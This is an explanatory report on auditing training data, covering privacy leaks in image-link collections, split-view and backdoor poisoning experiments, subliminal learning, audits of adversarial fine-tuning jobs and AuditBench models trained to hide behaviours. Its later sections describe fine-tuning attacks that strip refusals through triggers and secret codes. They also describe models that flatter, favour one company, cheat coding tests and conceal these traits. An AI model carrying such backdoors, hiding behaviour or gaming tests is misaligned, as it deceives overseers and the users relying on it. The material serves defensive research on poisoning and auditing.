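DataComp CommonPool, released in 2023 as a follow-up to LAION-5B, is a list of 12.8 billion links to pictures with captions. Its curators warned that it very probably included sensitive data, and their download tool blurs faces by default. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) tested how well these precautions worked.

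In April 2025 the researchers downloaded a random 0.1 per cent of the collection, or 12.8 million samples. They used software to scan the captions and any text inside the pictures for names, identity numbers and certain keywords. The software often flagged random digits as identity numbers, so the researchers inspected flagged items before counting them. They found credit cards with security codes, driving licences, passports and US Social Security numbers. They also found children's birth certificates, and a picture of an unconscious child in hospital with the child's full name in the caption.

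To estimate the number of résumés, the researchers searched for words such as "resume" and "cover letter". They found 3,770 pictures and could download 3,634 of them. They discarded those that were illegible, fake or not résumés, which left 805. They then looked for each person online and kept a résumé only if a public profile or news article matched at least three of its details, such as a middle name, job title or graduation year, which left 168. Some of these disclosed disabilities, criminal records or the birth dates of the person's children.

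Since the sample was a thousandth of CommonPool, Hong and colleagues estimate that the whole collection contains between 136,000 and 200,000 such résumés. The range accounts for sampling error, but not for résumés that the keyword search missed or that belonged to people with no public profile. Without the online check, the estimate would be about 805,000.

To test CommonPool's face blurring, researchers ran a second face detector, made by Amazon, on 100,000 random pictures from the collection. It reported faces in 1,445 pictures where CommonPool's own detector had found none, and the researchers confirmed human faces in 854 of them. At that rate, the download tool leaves faces unblurred in an estimated 100 to 119 million pictures across the collection. Most of the faces covered less than 400 square pixels, about 20 by 20, so the number of recognisable people is probably much smaller. Users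 can also switch the blurring off.

Software can more easily recognise and remove personal data that follows a fixed pattern, such as an email address, than data that can take almost any form, such as a résumé. *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?* (2026) describes an AI agent's audit of the Slovak part of FineWeb2, a collection of web text in many languages. The paper reports that 3.74 per cent of sampled documents contained placeholders where the curators' software had removed personal data. Only 0.009 per cent contained an email address that the software had missed, or about one document for every 400 with a placeholder.

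Auditors who clean a dataset can't recall copies of the original that are already in circulation. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) covers scanned documents that tobacco companies had to release in court cases. The scans included Social Security numbers, birth dates and home addresses of employees and job applicants who were not parties to the cases. The auditors released a version without these details, but the original is still available from its existing sources.

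### When a count is a lower bound

The counts for LAION-5B and CommonPool are lower bounds because people checked the items counted, but the searches missed others. Hash matching finds only pictures that someone has already reported. Classifiers and keyword searches overlook unusual cases, and Hong and colleagues analysed only English text. Estimates extrapolated from a sample are also too low, because the sample count leaves out the items that the search missed.

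Audits of Common Crawl often rely on classifiers without a person checking each page, so their counts can be too high or too low. In 2021 Luccioni and Viviano examined 1 per cent of Common Crawl's files, about 81 gigabytes. They found hate speech on 2 to 6 per cent of pages and sexually explicit content on about 2 per cent, according to *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb* (2025). The paper warns that a sample that is representative overall can still miss rare clusters of harmful pages, or patterns peculiar to one language. It describes an index of FineWeb, a large text collection derived from Common Crawl, that lets researchers search for harmful content instead of sampling.

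Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (2026) checked the archive for AI-written text by running a detector on 10,000 English-language pages from each of 49 crawls between January 2021 and July 2026. In the latest crawl, 10 per cent of pages showed significant signs of AI authorship. Among pages dated after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the figure was 35 per cent, although only 10 to 15 per cent of pages in a crawl carry a date.

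The early crawls give a rough measure of the detector's errors. It flagged about 1 per cent of .com pages from January 2021, nearly two years before ChatGPT came out, and most of those flags were presumably false. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) also compares the detector with a commercial one. The two agreed on 96 per cent of pages, but they would often agree by chance because both classify most pages as human-written. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was 0.61, where 1 is perfect agreement. The rise since 2022 is far too large for these errors to explain, but the detector's result for any single page is much less reliable than the overall trend.

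*A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive*, by Common Crawl's staff, covers 584,107 files that websites publish to give information to language models. A few contained prompt injections, which are instructions written to hijack an AI system that reads them.

### Links that change after the audit

About 30 per cent of the links that Thiel checked were dead, and 21.4 per cent of those in Hong and colleagues' CommonPool sample failed to download. Developers who downloaded the collections earlier may therefore hold pictures that the auditors never saw. Thiel thought this especially likely for abuse images, which tend to disappear from the web faster than other content. In 19 per cent of the CommonPool failures, the website refused permission, although it had served the same picture to the curators two years earlier.

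Other links still work but lead to a different picture. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) studied LAION-400M, a smaller predecessor of LAION-5B with 408 million links. Five months after its release, 175 million of the pictures had changed, and after nine months 183 million had. The comparison was strict, so many of these changes may have been only cropping or resizing.

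An attacker can also change the pictures by buying web domains whose owners have stopped paying for them. The buyer then controls what appears at the old links, but not the captions. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the curator and a later user see different data. They calculated that $60 a year would have bought control of at least 0.01 per cent of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 pictures.

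Researchers bought lapsed domains linked from ten datasets of image links and logged the visitors to find out whether anyone still downloaded the datasets. They served no images, but counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker who owned the domains could have poisoned. They also looked for signs that someone had already carried out the attack and found none. The one suspicious domain belonged to a speculator who was showing adverts.

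A proposed defence is to publish a cryptographic hash of every picture, so that the download tool can reject any that have changed. This would also reject harmless changes, so a user who enforces the check strictly might lose a large part of the dataset. The defence also works only if the tool checks the hashes. Two older face datasets include hashes, but nearly all the tools people use to download those datasets ignore them.

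LAION computed hashes for LAION-5B in early 2023 in response to this research, and later used them to find the abuse images. The hashes record the pictures as they were then, so they can't reveal changes made between the original collection and early 2023. Without hashes, an auditor's approval of a list of links doesn't cover the pictures that an earlier developer trained on or those that a later one will download.

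If a dataset comes as a set of files, every user can get the same copy that the auditor saw. But a fixed copy can also preserve a brief attack. Wikipedia publishes regular downloadable snapshots, and its software copies the articles in a predictable order. Carlini and colleagues point out that someone who edits an article just before it is copied can permanently put false text in the snapshot, even though editors usually reverse vandalism on the live site within minutes.

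Fixed copies also make it harder to withdraw material. Common Crawl agreed to remove *New York Times* articles from its archive, but *The Atlantic* later reported that they were still available. Tobitt (2026), in *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive*, quotes Common Crawl's director, Rich Skrenta, as replying that nobody there had ever claimed removal was "instantaneous or complete".

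### From open collections to private training data

These audits can prove that something is present in a dataset, but not that it is absent. They cover only published data, and leading developers keep their training data private. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reports that, as of March 2026, none of these developers had published even the summary of training data that EU law requires. Common Crawl is an imperfect substitute for the private data. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) uses it to estimate how much planted text could reach a model, but cautions that the big developers' own crawlers may visit different sites, at different intervals, and filter the results differently. For the same reason, Pew's 10 per cent is not an estimate of the AI-written share of any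 particular model's training data.

Faults in open collections matter because developers use these collections to train commercial models. Hong and colleagues note that the makers of Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and Google's Imagen all disclosed training on parts of LAION-5B. The *New York Times*, in its lawsuit against OpenAI, said Common Crawl made up 60 per cent of the training mix for GPT-3, a 2020 language model. Microsoft used Common Crawl for its MAI models after promising "clean and commercially licensed data", according to The Decoder's *Microsoft trained its MAI models on unlicensed web data*. Hong and colleagues could not establish whether any popular commercial model had been trained on CommonPool.

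When a developer has used an open collection, an audit of it gives outsiders specific questions to ask, such as whether the developer's filters removed the résumés. Outsiders need access to the filtered data to answer them. Thiel suspects that other image generators have the same problem as Stable Diffusion to varying degrees, but could examine LAION-5B only because its makers had published it. Hong and colleagues worry that audits like theirs may lead developers to disclose even less, for fear of legal trouble.

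## Experiments that plant harmful data in training sets

Researchers can test what a model learns from harmful data by planting some in a training set and comparing the resulting model with one trained on clean data. Because they know what they planted, they can also check whether a filter or a standard test would detect it.

### How many poisoned documents a backdoor needs

Researchers used to measure poisoning by the share of the training data that an attacker controls. One earlier series of pretraining experiments used 0.1 per cent. At that rate, an attacker would have to plant 260 million tokens in a training set of 260 billion, so it seemed that the volume of clean data would protect large models.

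Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights, giving each about 20 tokens of text per weight, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, which made eight combinations of model and dataset size. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random places in the data for each combination, and ran every version three times with different random seeds, producing 72 models.

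The backdoor made a model write gibberish whenever its prompt contained a particular trigger phrase. Souly and colleagues chose this behaviour because they could measure it during pretraining, before any fine-tuning. They used perplexity, which is higher for text that is harder to predict, and a rise of more than 50 meant noticeably garbled text. By the end of training, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 in the models trained with 250 or 500 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100.

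Model size made little difference. The largest model, with 13 billion weights, was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, yet 250 documents were enough for both. Those documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035 per cent of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's.

This is a problem for an auditor who sets limits as percentages. If the auditor tolerates bad data up to 0.001 per cent of tokens, the largest model's training set could contain about 1,550 bad documents of the length Souly and colleagues used, six times as many as the backdoor needed. A set of 5.9 trillion tokens, the size of Olmo 3's, could contain about 35,000. The same percentage allows more bad documents as datasets grow, and a certificate that a dataset is 99.999 per cent clean could be accurate even if the dataset contained a working backdoor. A limit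 on the number of bad documents would make more sense, but random sampling could hardly ever confirm that a large dataset met it.

A training set with fewer than 250 poisoned documents is not necessarily safe. Souly and colleagues tested no number between 100 and 250, and their smaller experiments needed different amounts. In one, they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch from English to German when the text contained a trigger. It took between 50 and 90 poisoned examples for the backdoor to work more than 80 per cent of the time, whether the whole set held 1,000 examples or 100,000. When they varied the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, the number needed for a set of 1,000 ranged from 20 to 90. An auditor would therefore need the settings of the training run, as well as the data, to guess how many poisoned examples would be enough to create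 a backdoor.

Producing gibberish is a very simple behaviour to teach a model. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cautions that the result doesn't prove 250 documents could make a frontier model secretly send out data. The largest model in the experiment was far smaller than today's leading ones, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviours need more documents. They present strong evidence that the share of poisoned data is the wrong measure for simple backdoors in models of up to 13 billion weights, but applying this to frontier models is an extrapolation.

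### Whether the poison survives later training

A backdoor in a base model matters to users only if it survives the training that follows. Souly and colleagues tested this by giving the German-switching backdoor to Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights. Further pretraining on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor, at a rate that depended on how they had spread the poison through the data. In a separate fine-tuning experiment, they put all the poisoned examples first, and training on 100,000 clean examples afterwards reduced the backdoor's success rate to almost zero.

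They also simulated safety training by fine-tuning the poisoned models on German questions with English answers. A hundred of these examples cut the success rate in GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30 per cent, and longer fine-tuning brought it close to zero in Pythia. This test favoured the defender, because the examples directly contradicted the planted behaviour. A developer who doesn't know what an attacker has planted may not train against it.

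Evidence is mixed on whether larger models retain more of what was planted after further training. Souly and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Hubinger and colleagues in which backdoors were more likely to survive safety training in larger models, though the researchers had installed those backdoors after pretraining. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* found the opposite trend. Its experiments planted text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, and then fine-tuned the models on clean conversations. A model with 65 million weights kept about 40 per cent of the planted preference, while one with 709 million kept less than 15 per cent. Both models are tiny by current standards, so neither study shows what would happen in a frontier model.

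Much planted text would also disappear before training. In the same paper's simulation, the filters that developers use to clean web text removed about 94 per cent of the poisoned pages. They removed a similar share of the same pages without the poison, so they were discarding poor pages rather than detecting poison. Some developers also have an AI model rewrite web text before training on it. Rewriting removed the signal from gibberish-style poison but preserved about two-thirds of planted false claims. The behaviour that Souly and colleagues studied may therefore be one of the easier ones to remove by accident. An auditor who searches only the raw pool could find poison that never reached the model.

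### False medical information

A planted false claim can do harm without any trigger. Alber and colleagues tested this with medical text in a study published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a summary from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, describes the study as a simulated attack on a popular training dataset. According to NYU Langone, the medical centre whose neurosurgeon Eric Oermann led the team, the dataset was the Pile, an open collection of text.

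*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review, describes an experiment in which researchers planted AI-written medical misinformation in training data. When the misinformation made up 0.001 per cent of the data, harmful answers increased by 4.8 per cent, while scores on standard language benchmarks stayed the same. Souly and colleagues' backdoor also barely changed benchmark scores. The poisoned Pythia model scored within about one percentage point of the clean one on eight common benchmarks.

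An increase of 4.8 per cent is much harder to notice than a collapse into gibberish. The researchers could detect it because they had a clean model to compare against. An auditor who has only the finished model could easily mistake a few extra bad answers for ordinary errors. Another medical review, *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*, concludes that benchmark performance can't be the primary evidence of safety and recommends testing specifically for planted misinformation.

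Alber and colleagues also built software that compares a model's answers with a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships between medical concepts, such as which drugs treat which diseases. It flags answers that conflict with the graph. NYU Langone reports that the software caught 91.9 per cent of the harmful content from poisoned models, in near real time and on consumer-grade hardware. Its precision was 81.3 per cent, so nearly one flag in five was a false alarm. The proportion of false alarms would be higher for a model that gives harmful answers less often.

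This method screens a model's answers rather than its training data. A hospital could use it to protect patients from a model whose data nobody can inspect, but an auditor could not use it to determine whether someone had poisoned the data or which documents to remove. The method also depends on a reliable graph of established facts, which medicine has and many other subjects lack.

### Traits carried by unrelated data

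A doctor could recognise the false claims in the planted medical articles. But in subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, a model picks up a trait from data unrelated to that trait, so a reader would find nothing wrong in the data.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with open models in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They told one model, the teacher, that it loved a certain animal, and asked it to continue lists of random numbers. Software discarded any response that contained anything except numbers in the right format. They fine-tuned a second model, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining responses, without telling it about the animal. Finally, they asked the student about its favourite animal in 50 ways, 100 times each.

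Before training, the student (a version of Alibaba's Qwen model) mentioned wolves in 8.9 per cent of its answers. After training on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves, the figure ranged from 1 to 50.4 per cent, depending on the training settings. Other animals needed different settings. A preference for dolphins didn't transfer at all, and Meta's Llama 3.1 showed no effect.

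The leading explanation is that a language model uses the same weights for many unrelated things, so adjusting them to make one number more likely can also make certain words more likely. A teacher model that favours wolves produces slightly different numbers from one that doesn't, and as the student learns to imitate those numbers, its weights also shift towards wolves. Nief and colleagues cite evidence from Schrodi and colleagues, who identified the numbers that the teacher and student would predict differently. When they excluded only those numbers from training, the effect disappeared.

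These accidental links between numbers and animals depend on a model's particular weights, which would explain why the student must start from the same model as the teacher. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, say that Cloud and colleagues established this requirement. An outsider who plants numbers on a website would therefore have trouble using subliminal learning against a company whose base model is secret. But developers often fine-tune a model on text from an earlier version or a sibling of that model, which meets the requirement. An auditor can't find the trait by reading the text, but can ask which model wrote it and what instructions that model had, so provenance records are useful even for data that looks harmless.

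Researchers disagree about how much this matters in practice. Nief and colleagues consider subliminal learning a fragile by-product of LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original weights unchanged. In their experiments the effect vanished when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. When they removed the student's usual system prompt before asking about animals, the rate for wolves fell from 50.4 to 12.9 per cent.

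Clarke and colleagues partly disagree. They found that a student model could acquire a trait when they trained all its weights, although in most of those runs it lost the trait as training continued. Cloud and colleagues had found the effect most reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, using the company's fine-tuning service. OpenAI doesn't disclose how that service trains its models, so outsiders can't tell whether LoRA explains those results too.

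### When clean data strengthens the poison

Clean data made little difference to the backdoors in Souly and colleagues' experiments, but Clarke and colleagues found cases where a backdoor appeared only after they added clean data.

Their main experiment combines subliminal learning with a trigger. A teacher model instructed to answer only in German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers in response to requests that all included the same user name. A student model trained on these lists alone never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction. A student trained on the mixture answered in German 72 per cent of the time when a prompt contained the name, and never when it didn't. An equally long run on the poisoned lists alone had no effect, so the extra training wasn't the cause. Using 20 times as many poisoned lists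 and no clean ones raised the rate to 4 per cent at most.

The same thing happened without a teacher. In one experiment, the poisoned examples used bird names that had gone out of use since the 1830s, and the model began to answer other questions as if it were the 19th century. In another, the researchers mislabelled handwritten digits that carried a small white patch, and a simple image classifier learned to misclassify other digits with the patch. The table shows how often the planted behaviour occurred when the trigger was present.

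| Planted behaviour | Model | Poisoned data alone | With clean data added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering in German | Qwen3-8B | 0% | 72.0% |
| Answering in German | Gemma-3-4b-it | 0% | 98.7% |
| Answering as if in the 19th century | Qwen3-8B | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Misaligned answers | Qwen3-8B | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| Reading marked digits as 7 | Small image classifier | 9.8% | 60.5% |

The experiment on misaligned answers is the most relevant to safety but found the weakest effect. It tested inoculation prompting, a precaution for developers whose data includes examples of cheating. The developer adds a special instruction that explicitly asks for the cheating, so that the model learns to cheat only when told to. Clarke and colleagues trained a student model on examples of a model gaming its graders, then asked the student unrelated questions and counted misaligned answers, such as harmful or hostile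 ones. When the training data also included clean examples with a normal instruction, the rate of misaligned answers more than doubled under the special instruction. Under the normal instruction it stayed at about 4 per cent, the same as the untrained model, so a test that never used the special instruction would have missed the change.

Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a simple statistical model. In the poisoned data, the task (continuing lists of numbers) and the trigger (the name) always appear together, so the student can't tell which of them goes with German. The task is the more prominent of the two, and training tends to attribute the behaviour to it. The student then has no reason to speak German in an ordinary conversation, which involves no lists of numbers. Clean examples show the same task without German, which leaves the name as the only plausible cue. In their model,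 the share of the teacher's trait that the student shows when it sees the trigger is

$$L = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{c}{n_p} + \dfrac{c}{a + q\,n_c}},$$

where $n_p$ is the number of poisoned examples and $n_c$ the number of clean ones. The value of $q$ runs from 0, for clean data unrelated to the poison, to 1, for clean data that matches it except for the trigger and the trait. The constants $a$ and $c$ represent how strongly training resists attributing the behaviour to the task and to the trigger.

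With the illustrative values Clarke and colleagues chose, $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give $L \approx 0.03$. Adding 5,000 closely matching clean examples raises $L$ to 0.63, and adding 100,000 instead raises it to 0.76. Adding unrelated data leaves it at 0.03. The formula roughly reproduces the German experiment, where replacing all the clean lists with general instructions eliminated the effect. It doesn't explain why a very large amount of poison can work without clean data, as it did for Gemma at around 50,000 examples.

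These results suggest that an auditor can't clear a batch of data by testing it in isolation. Suppose an auditor fine-tunes a model on only the 5,000 examples that one contractor delivered, and passes the batch because the model behaves normally. The developer then mixes the batch with similar examples from other contractors, and the mixture creates a backdoor that neither part would have created alone. To catch the backdoor, the auditor would have to test a model trained on the full mixture, using prompts that resemble each contractor's data.

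Nobody knows how often this happens outside a laboratory. Clarke and colleagues built the poisoned data themselves and did not test pretraining. Apart from the image classifier, they tested only two small models, almost always with LoRA. They also list earlier experiments in which clean data weakened the poison. In one, a backdoor failed when poisoned examples made up less than about 5 per cent of the human preference data used in fine-tuning. In another, taking a quarter of the data from an unbiased teacher nearly stopped subliminal learning. So the rule that only the number of poisoned documents matters does not hold for every kind of poison, though it fits Souly and colleagues' backdoors well.

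One possible defence is to remove or standardise anything that identifies where an example came from, such as a contractor's template, before mixing the data. The model would then have no marker to use as a trigger. Clarke and colleagues propose this defence but have not tested it. It could make an auditor's work harder if the developer doesn't keep a separate record of the original labels.

### What filters catch and miss

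Developers usually rely on software to screen training data. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found that no data-level defence they tested could reliably remove the effect of their poison, though the same filters did catch cruder poison. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) found that harmful training data could pass screening in a deliberately one-sided test of one of Anthropic's several defences.

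If a filter flags nothing, that is good evidence against crude poisoning, such as explicit harmful instructions or strange strings of characters, but weak evidence against poisoning by a skilled attacker who has tested the data against similar filters.

*Alignment Forecasting* (2026) describes a system that predicts how a dataset will change a model's behaviour, then passes its predictions to a classifier that removes individual examples. The predictions helped the classifier identify problematic examples more accurately. The researchers also tested the system on UltraChat, a real dataset of conversations that OpenAI's fine-tuning filter had accepted. Removing the examples it flagged often made the resulting models less misaligned, although an ordinary classifier did equally well for one of the four models tested.

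Some harmful data may contain nothing that a filter could flag. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) compared two ways of teaching a model the same false claim. One dataset described a world in which the claim was true, while the other left the model more aware that it was false. The second dataset made the model more misaligned, although the researchers could see no difference in harmful content between the two. Standard tests could still detect the problem after training because the misalignment appeared across many kinds of question. The researchers expect that misalignment tied to a particular trigger would be much harder to detect, and that their filters would be no more likely to flag the data behind it.

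## Trials of auditors who have both the dataset and the model

Filters usually judge training examples one at a time, so an attacker can get past them with examples that each look harmless. An auditor who has the model as well as the dataset can test what the model learned from those examples. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) measures how much this helps, using an AI agent as the auditor.

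One study examined fine-tuning services, through which companies such as OpenAI let customers train a copy of a commercial model on their own examples. A customer can misuse such a service to undo the model's safety training. The company is well placed to notice because, unlike most outside auditors, it has the customer's dataset, the original model and the fine-tuned model.

### Thirteen fine-tuning jobs

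The researchers recreated eight published attacks by fine-tuning versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through OpenAI's service. Two taught the model to drop its refusals whenever a particular system prompt appeared. Another hid such examples in a harmless dataset, where they made up 1 per cent of the total. Two taught the model a secret code in which it would answer requests that it refused in plain English. Two trained the model on insecure code, which can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects, and in one of these the insecure code appeared only with a trigger. The last used lists of numbers written by a misaligned model, as in subliminal learning.

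OpenAI's moderation software flagged nothing in most of these datasets. In the dataset where 1 per cent of the examples were harmful, it flagged only harmless examples.

An auditor could easily misjudge some of the five benign jobs. One dataset was in Kashmiri, a language with little training data, and another contained insecure code written for teaching. The others covered general instructions, rated answers and the role of proteins in disease.

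Egler and colleagues instructed the auditor, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, to investigate each job and give it a risk score from 0 to 10. They ran 20 audits of every job with each set of tools, for a total of 160 audits of harmful jobs and 100 of benign ones per set. They chose a threshold score and counted every job at or above it as flagged. The table shows the share of audits of harmful jobs that flagged the job at three false positive rates.

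| What the auditor could use | 0% false positives | 1% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard benchmark only | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Model queries only | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Dataset only | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Dataset and queries | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| Dataset, queries and standard benchmark | 1.9% | 35.6% | 58.8% |
| Dataset, queries and tailored benchmark | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| Dataset, queries and summaries of the dataset | 41.9% | 43.7% | 51.1% |
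| Dataset, queries, tailored benchmark and summaries | 0% | 4.2% | 59.5% |
| All of the previous row, plus a tool for running code | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

### Using the data to decide what to ask

Model queries alone detected almost none of the harmful models, because most behaved normally in ordinary conversation. The standard benchmark sends a model 330 harmful requests in plain English and counts how many it answers. A model that misbehaves only in code will refuse them and appear safe.

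The dataset gives the auditor the information needed to work out the codes. One of the codes replaces each letter with another. In one audit, the agent read three training examples, worked out the substitutions and sent both models a coded request for bomb-making instructions. The original model couldn't make sense of the message, but the fine-tuned one gave a harmful answer in the same code. The other code hides a message in the last word of each line of a poem. The agent wrote a poem asking how to steal a credit card number, then ran a short program to extract the answer from the poem it got back.

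The tailored benchmark applies this idea to all 330 requests. The auditor can translate them into the code, add a suspected trigger to them or run them with the system prompt from the training data. When the auditor had this benchmark instead of the standard one, detection rose from 1.9 to 45.3 per cent at a false positive rate of zero.

An auditor who reads only a few examples will probably miss an attack confined to 1 per cent of the dataset. With the summary tool, a second AI model read the whole dataset in chunks of 100 examples and copied out anything suspicious, which let the auditor catch the attack hidden among harmless examples.

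Subliminal learning was the hardest attack to detect because the numbers in the dataset showed no visible sign of it. When the auditor did catch it, the auditor was often following a mistaken theory that the instruction to reply with "just the numbers" bypassed the model's safeguards. It tried the phrase on the model and got harmful answers.

### Why more tools did not always help

With every tool available, the auditor gave a score of 9 or more in 90 of the 160 harmful audits and one of the 100 benign ones, which gives the 56.2 per cent detection rate at 1 per cent false positives. Raising the threshold to 10 eliminates the false positive but leaves only 10 detections, or 6.2 per cent. An auditor with just the dataset detected 18.1 per cent with no false positives.

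A single high score for a benign job can therefore change the result greatly. Adding summaries to the tailored benchmark cut detection at 1 per cent false positives from 47.7 to 4.2 per cent, and then adding the tool for running code raised it to 56.2 per cent. The tools are unlikely to explain such large changes. At 5 per cent false positives, where one or two stray scores matter less, detection was between 57 and 61 per cent with all three sets of tools.

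Extra tools also gave the auditor more chances to find fault with benign fine-tuning jobs, sometimes with good reason. The model trained on Kashmiri occasionally failed to refuse harmful requests, although its answers were not very coherent. But the auditor wrongly rated the protein dataset as risky because it mistook the contents for false medical information. Egler and colleagues acknowledge that a sufficiently skilled auditor can get even a benign model to misbehave, so at some point a harmful answer stops being evidence about the fine-tuning data.

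Pooling several audits worked better than adding tools. In a separate test, a lead auditor read the reports of ten audits that had used only the dataset and model queries, then investigated further before giving its own score. It caught 49.4 per cent of harmful jobs with no false positives, compared with 5.6 per cent for single audits with the same tools. Each single audit cost about $1, while the average fine-tuning job cost $120, so a company could afford to run ten.

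### Most alerts would be false

In the trial, harmful audits outnumbered benign ones, and 90 of the 91 alerts from the full set of tools were correct. A real fine-tuning service presumably has far more honest customers than attackers. Suppose it handles 100,000 jobs, of which 100 are harmful. At 56 per cent detection, the auditor flags 56 of the harmful jobs. At 1 per cent false positives, it also flags 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones. The share of alerts that are correct is

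$$\frac{56}{56+999}\approx 5.3\%.$$

The other 44 harmful jobs go through. If a person needed an hour to review each of the 1,055 alerts, the work would take about six months. A company that instead blocked every flagged job automatically would turn away about 18 honest customers for each attacker it stopped.

The false positive rate is uncertain because it comes from one false alarm in 100 audits of only five jobs. If the true rate were 4 per cent, a trial of 100 audits would produce one false alarm or none about 9 per cent of the time. In the example, a rate of 4 per cent would mean nearly 4,000 false alerts, and only 1.4 per cent of alerts would be correct. But Egler and colleagues picked difficult benign jobs, so the rate for ordinary customers could be lower than 1 per cent.

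If a second audit of the flagged jobs had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first audit's, it would again flag about 31 of the 56 harmful jobs and 10 of the 999 harmless ones, so about three-quarters of the remaining alerts would be correct. But an auditor that mistakes protein data for medical misinformation will probably do so again. A second check by a different method, or by a person who can ask the customer what the data is for, should remove more false alarms.

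The same auditor is much more useful when there is already reason to suspect a job. If one job in ten is harmful, 86 per cent of its alerts are correct. A company could reserve its most thorough audits for new accounts, or for customers whose fine-tuned models have drawn complaints.

Attackers will also adapt to audits. The researchers failed to distract the auditor with misleading training examples, but they expect that a more sophisticated attacker could succeed, perhaps with examples containing instructions to ignore anything suspicious.

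### Auditors who have only the model

An outside auditor may have to look for a hidden behaviour without seeing the training data. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models to test how well auditors do this. Earlier trials used teams of people, who can't repeat the exercise once they know the answer.

The researchers trained versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 to show one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering every user or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. For each behaviour, they trained some models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with as many ordinary ones, and others on 40,000 invented documents that described a model behaving that way. The models often disclosed the behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them not to, using two methods. The milder method used good examples of concealment, and the stronger one also penalised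 disclosure.

An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses at the end of each investigation and succeeded if any was right. Every model had something to find, so the trial didn't measure false positives. The success rates therefore look better than they would under Egler and colleagues' setup, where the auditor had to separate harmful models from benign ones.

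Success depended heavily on how the model had been trained. Averaged over the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3 per cent of runs on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the milder training against confession. It succeeded in 22.2 per cent of runs on models that had learned from demonstrations and had the stronger training. A tool that works well on the first kind of model may be useless on the second, and an auditor of a commercial model cannot know which kind it resembles more.

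The agent succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time using ordinary conversation alone. The three best tools raised this to between 51.6 and 58 per cent, and none of them needed access to the model's internals. The first, plain text completion, made the model continue a piece of raw text outside any conversation. The second made it write the user's next message instead of its own reply, and the third forced its answer to begin with chosen words. All three tools used a helper model to write a varied batch of prompts. When the agent had to write its own prompts for the same techniques, it did no better than with ordinary conversation. In two-thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never used it.

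These tools seem to work partly by recovering some of the training data. One model had been trained to give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. When asked to write the user's side of a conversation, it invented users who said they worked there, because its training conversations had contained such users. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different companies and found the favouritism. Text completion worked best on models trained on documents, with success rates above 80 per cent, but these gains largely disappeared on the hardest models.

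Tools for examining the model's internals raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the easiest models, but lowered it by about 4 percentage points on models with the stronger training against confession. One tool altered the model's internal activity to make it more honest, but the altered models often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads. In other runs the agent had good evidence and misread it. For example, when it audited a model that cheated on impossible coding problems by writing answers to fit the tests, one tool pointed to competitive programming, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code.

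Sheshadri and colleagues caution that narrow fine-tuning of this kind may leave clearer traces than behaviour that develops over a whole training run, so real cases could be even harder to audit.

### Filtering hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro

A developer can also make a true claim about its data that gives little information about what its model can do. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro after removing material on cyberattacks from the model's training data. The weights were to be public, which would leave Moonshot with little control over their use.

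According to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*, Moonshot found hacking content in the text it used for mid-training, the stage between general pretraining and fine-tuning. Its reinforcement learning also included tasks on finding security flaws. The company removed the material from both stages and kept general programming data.

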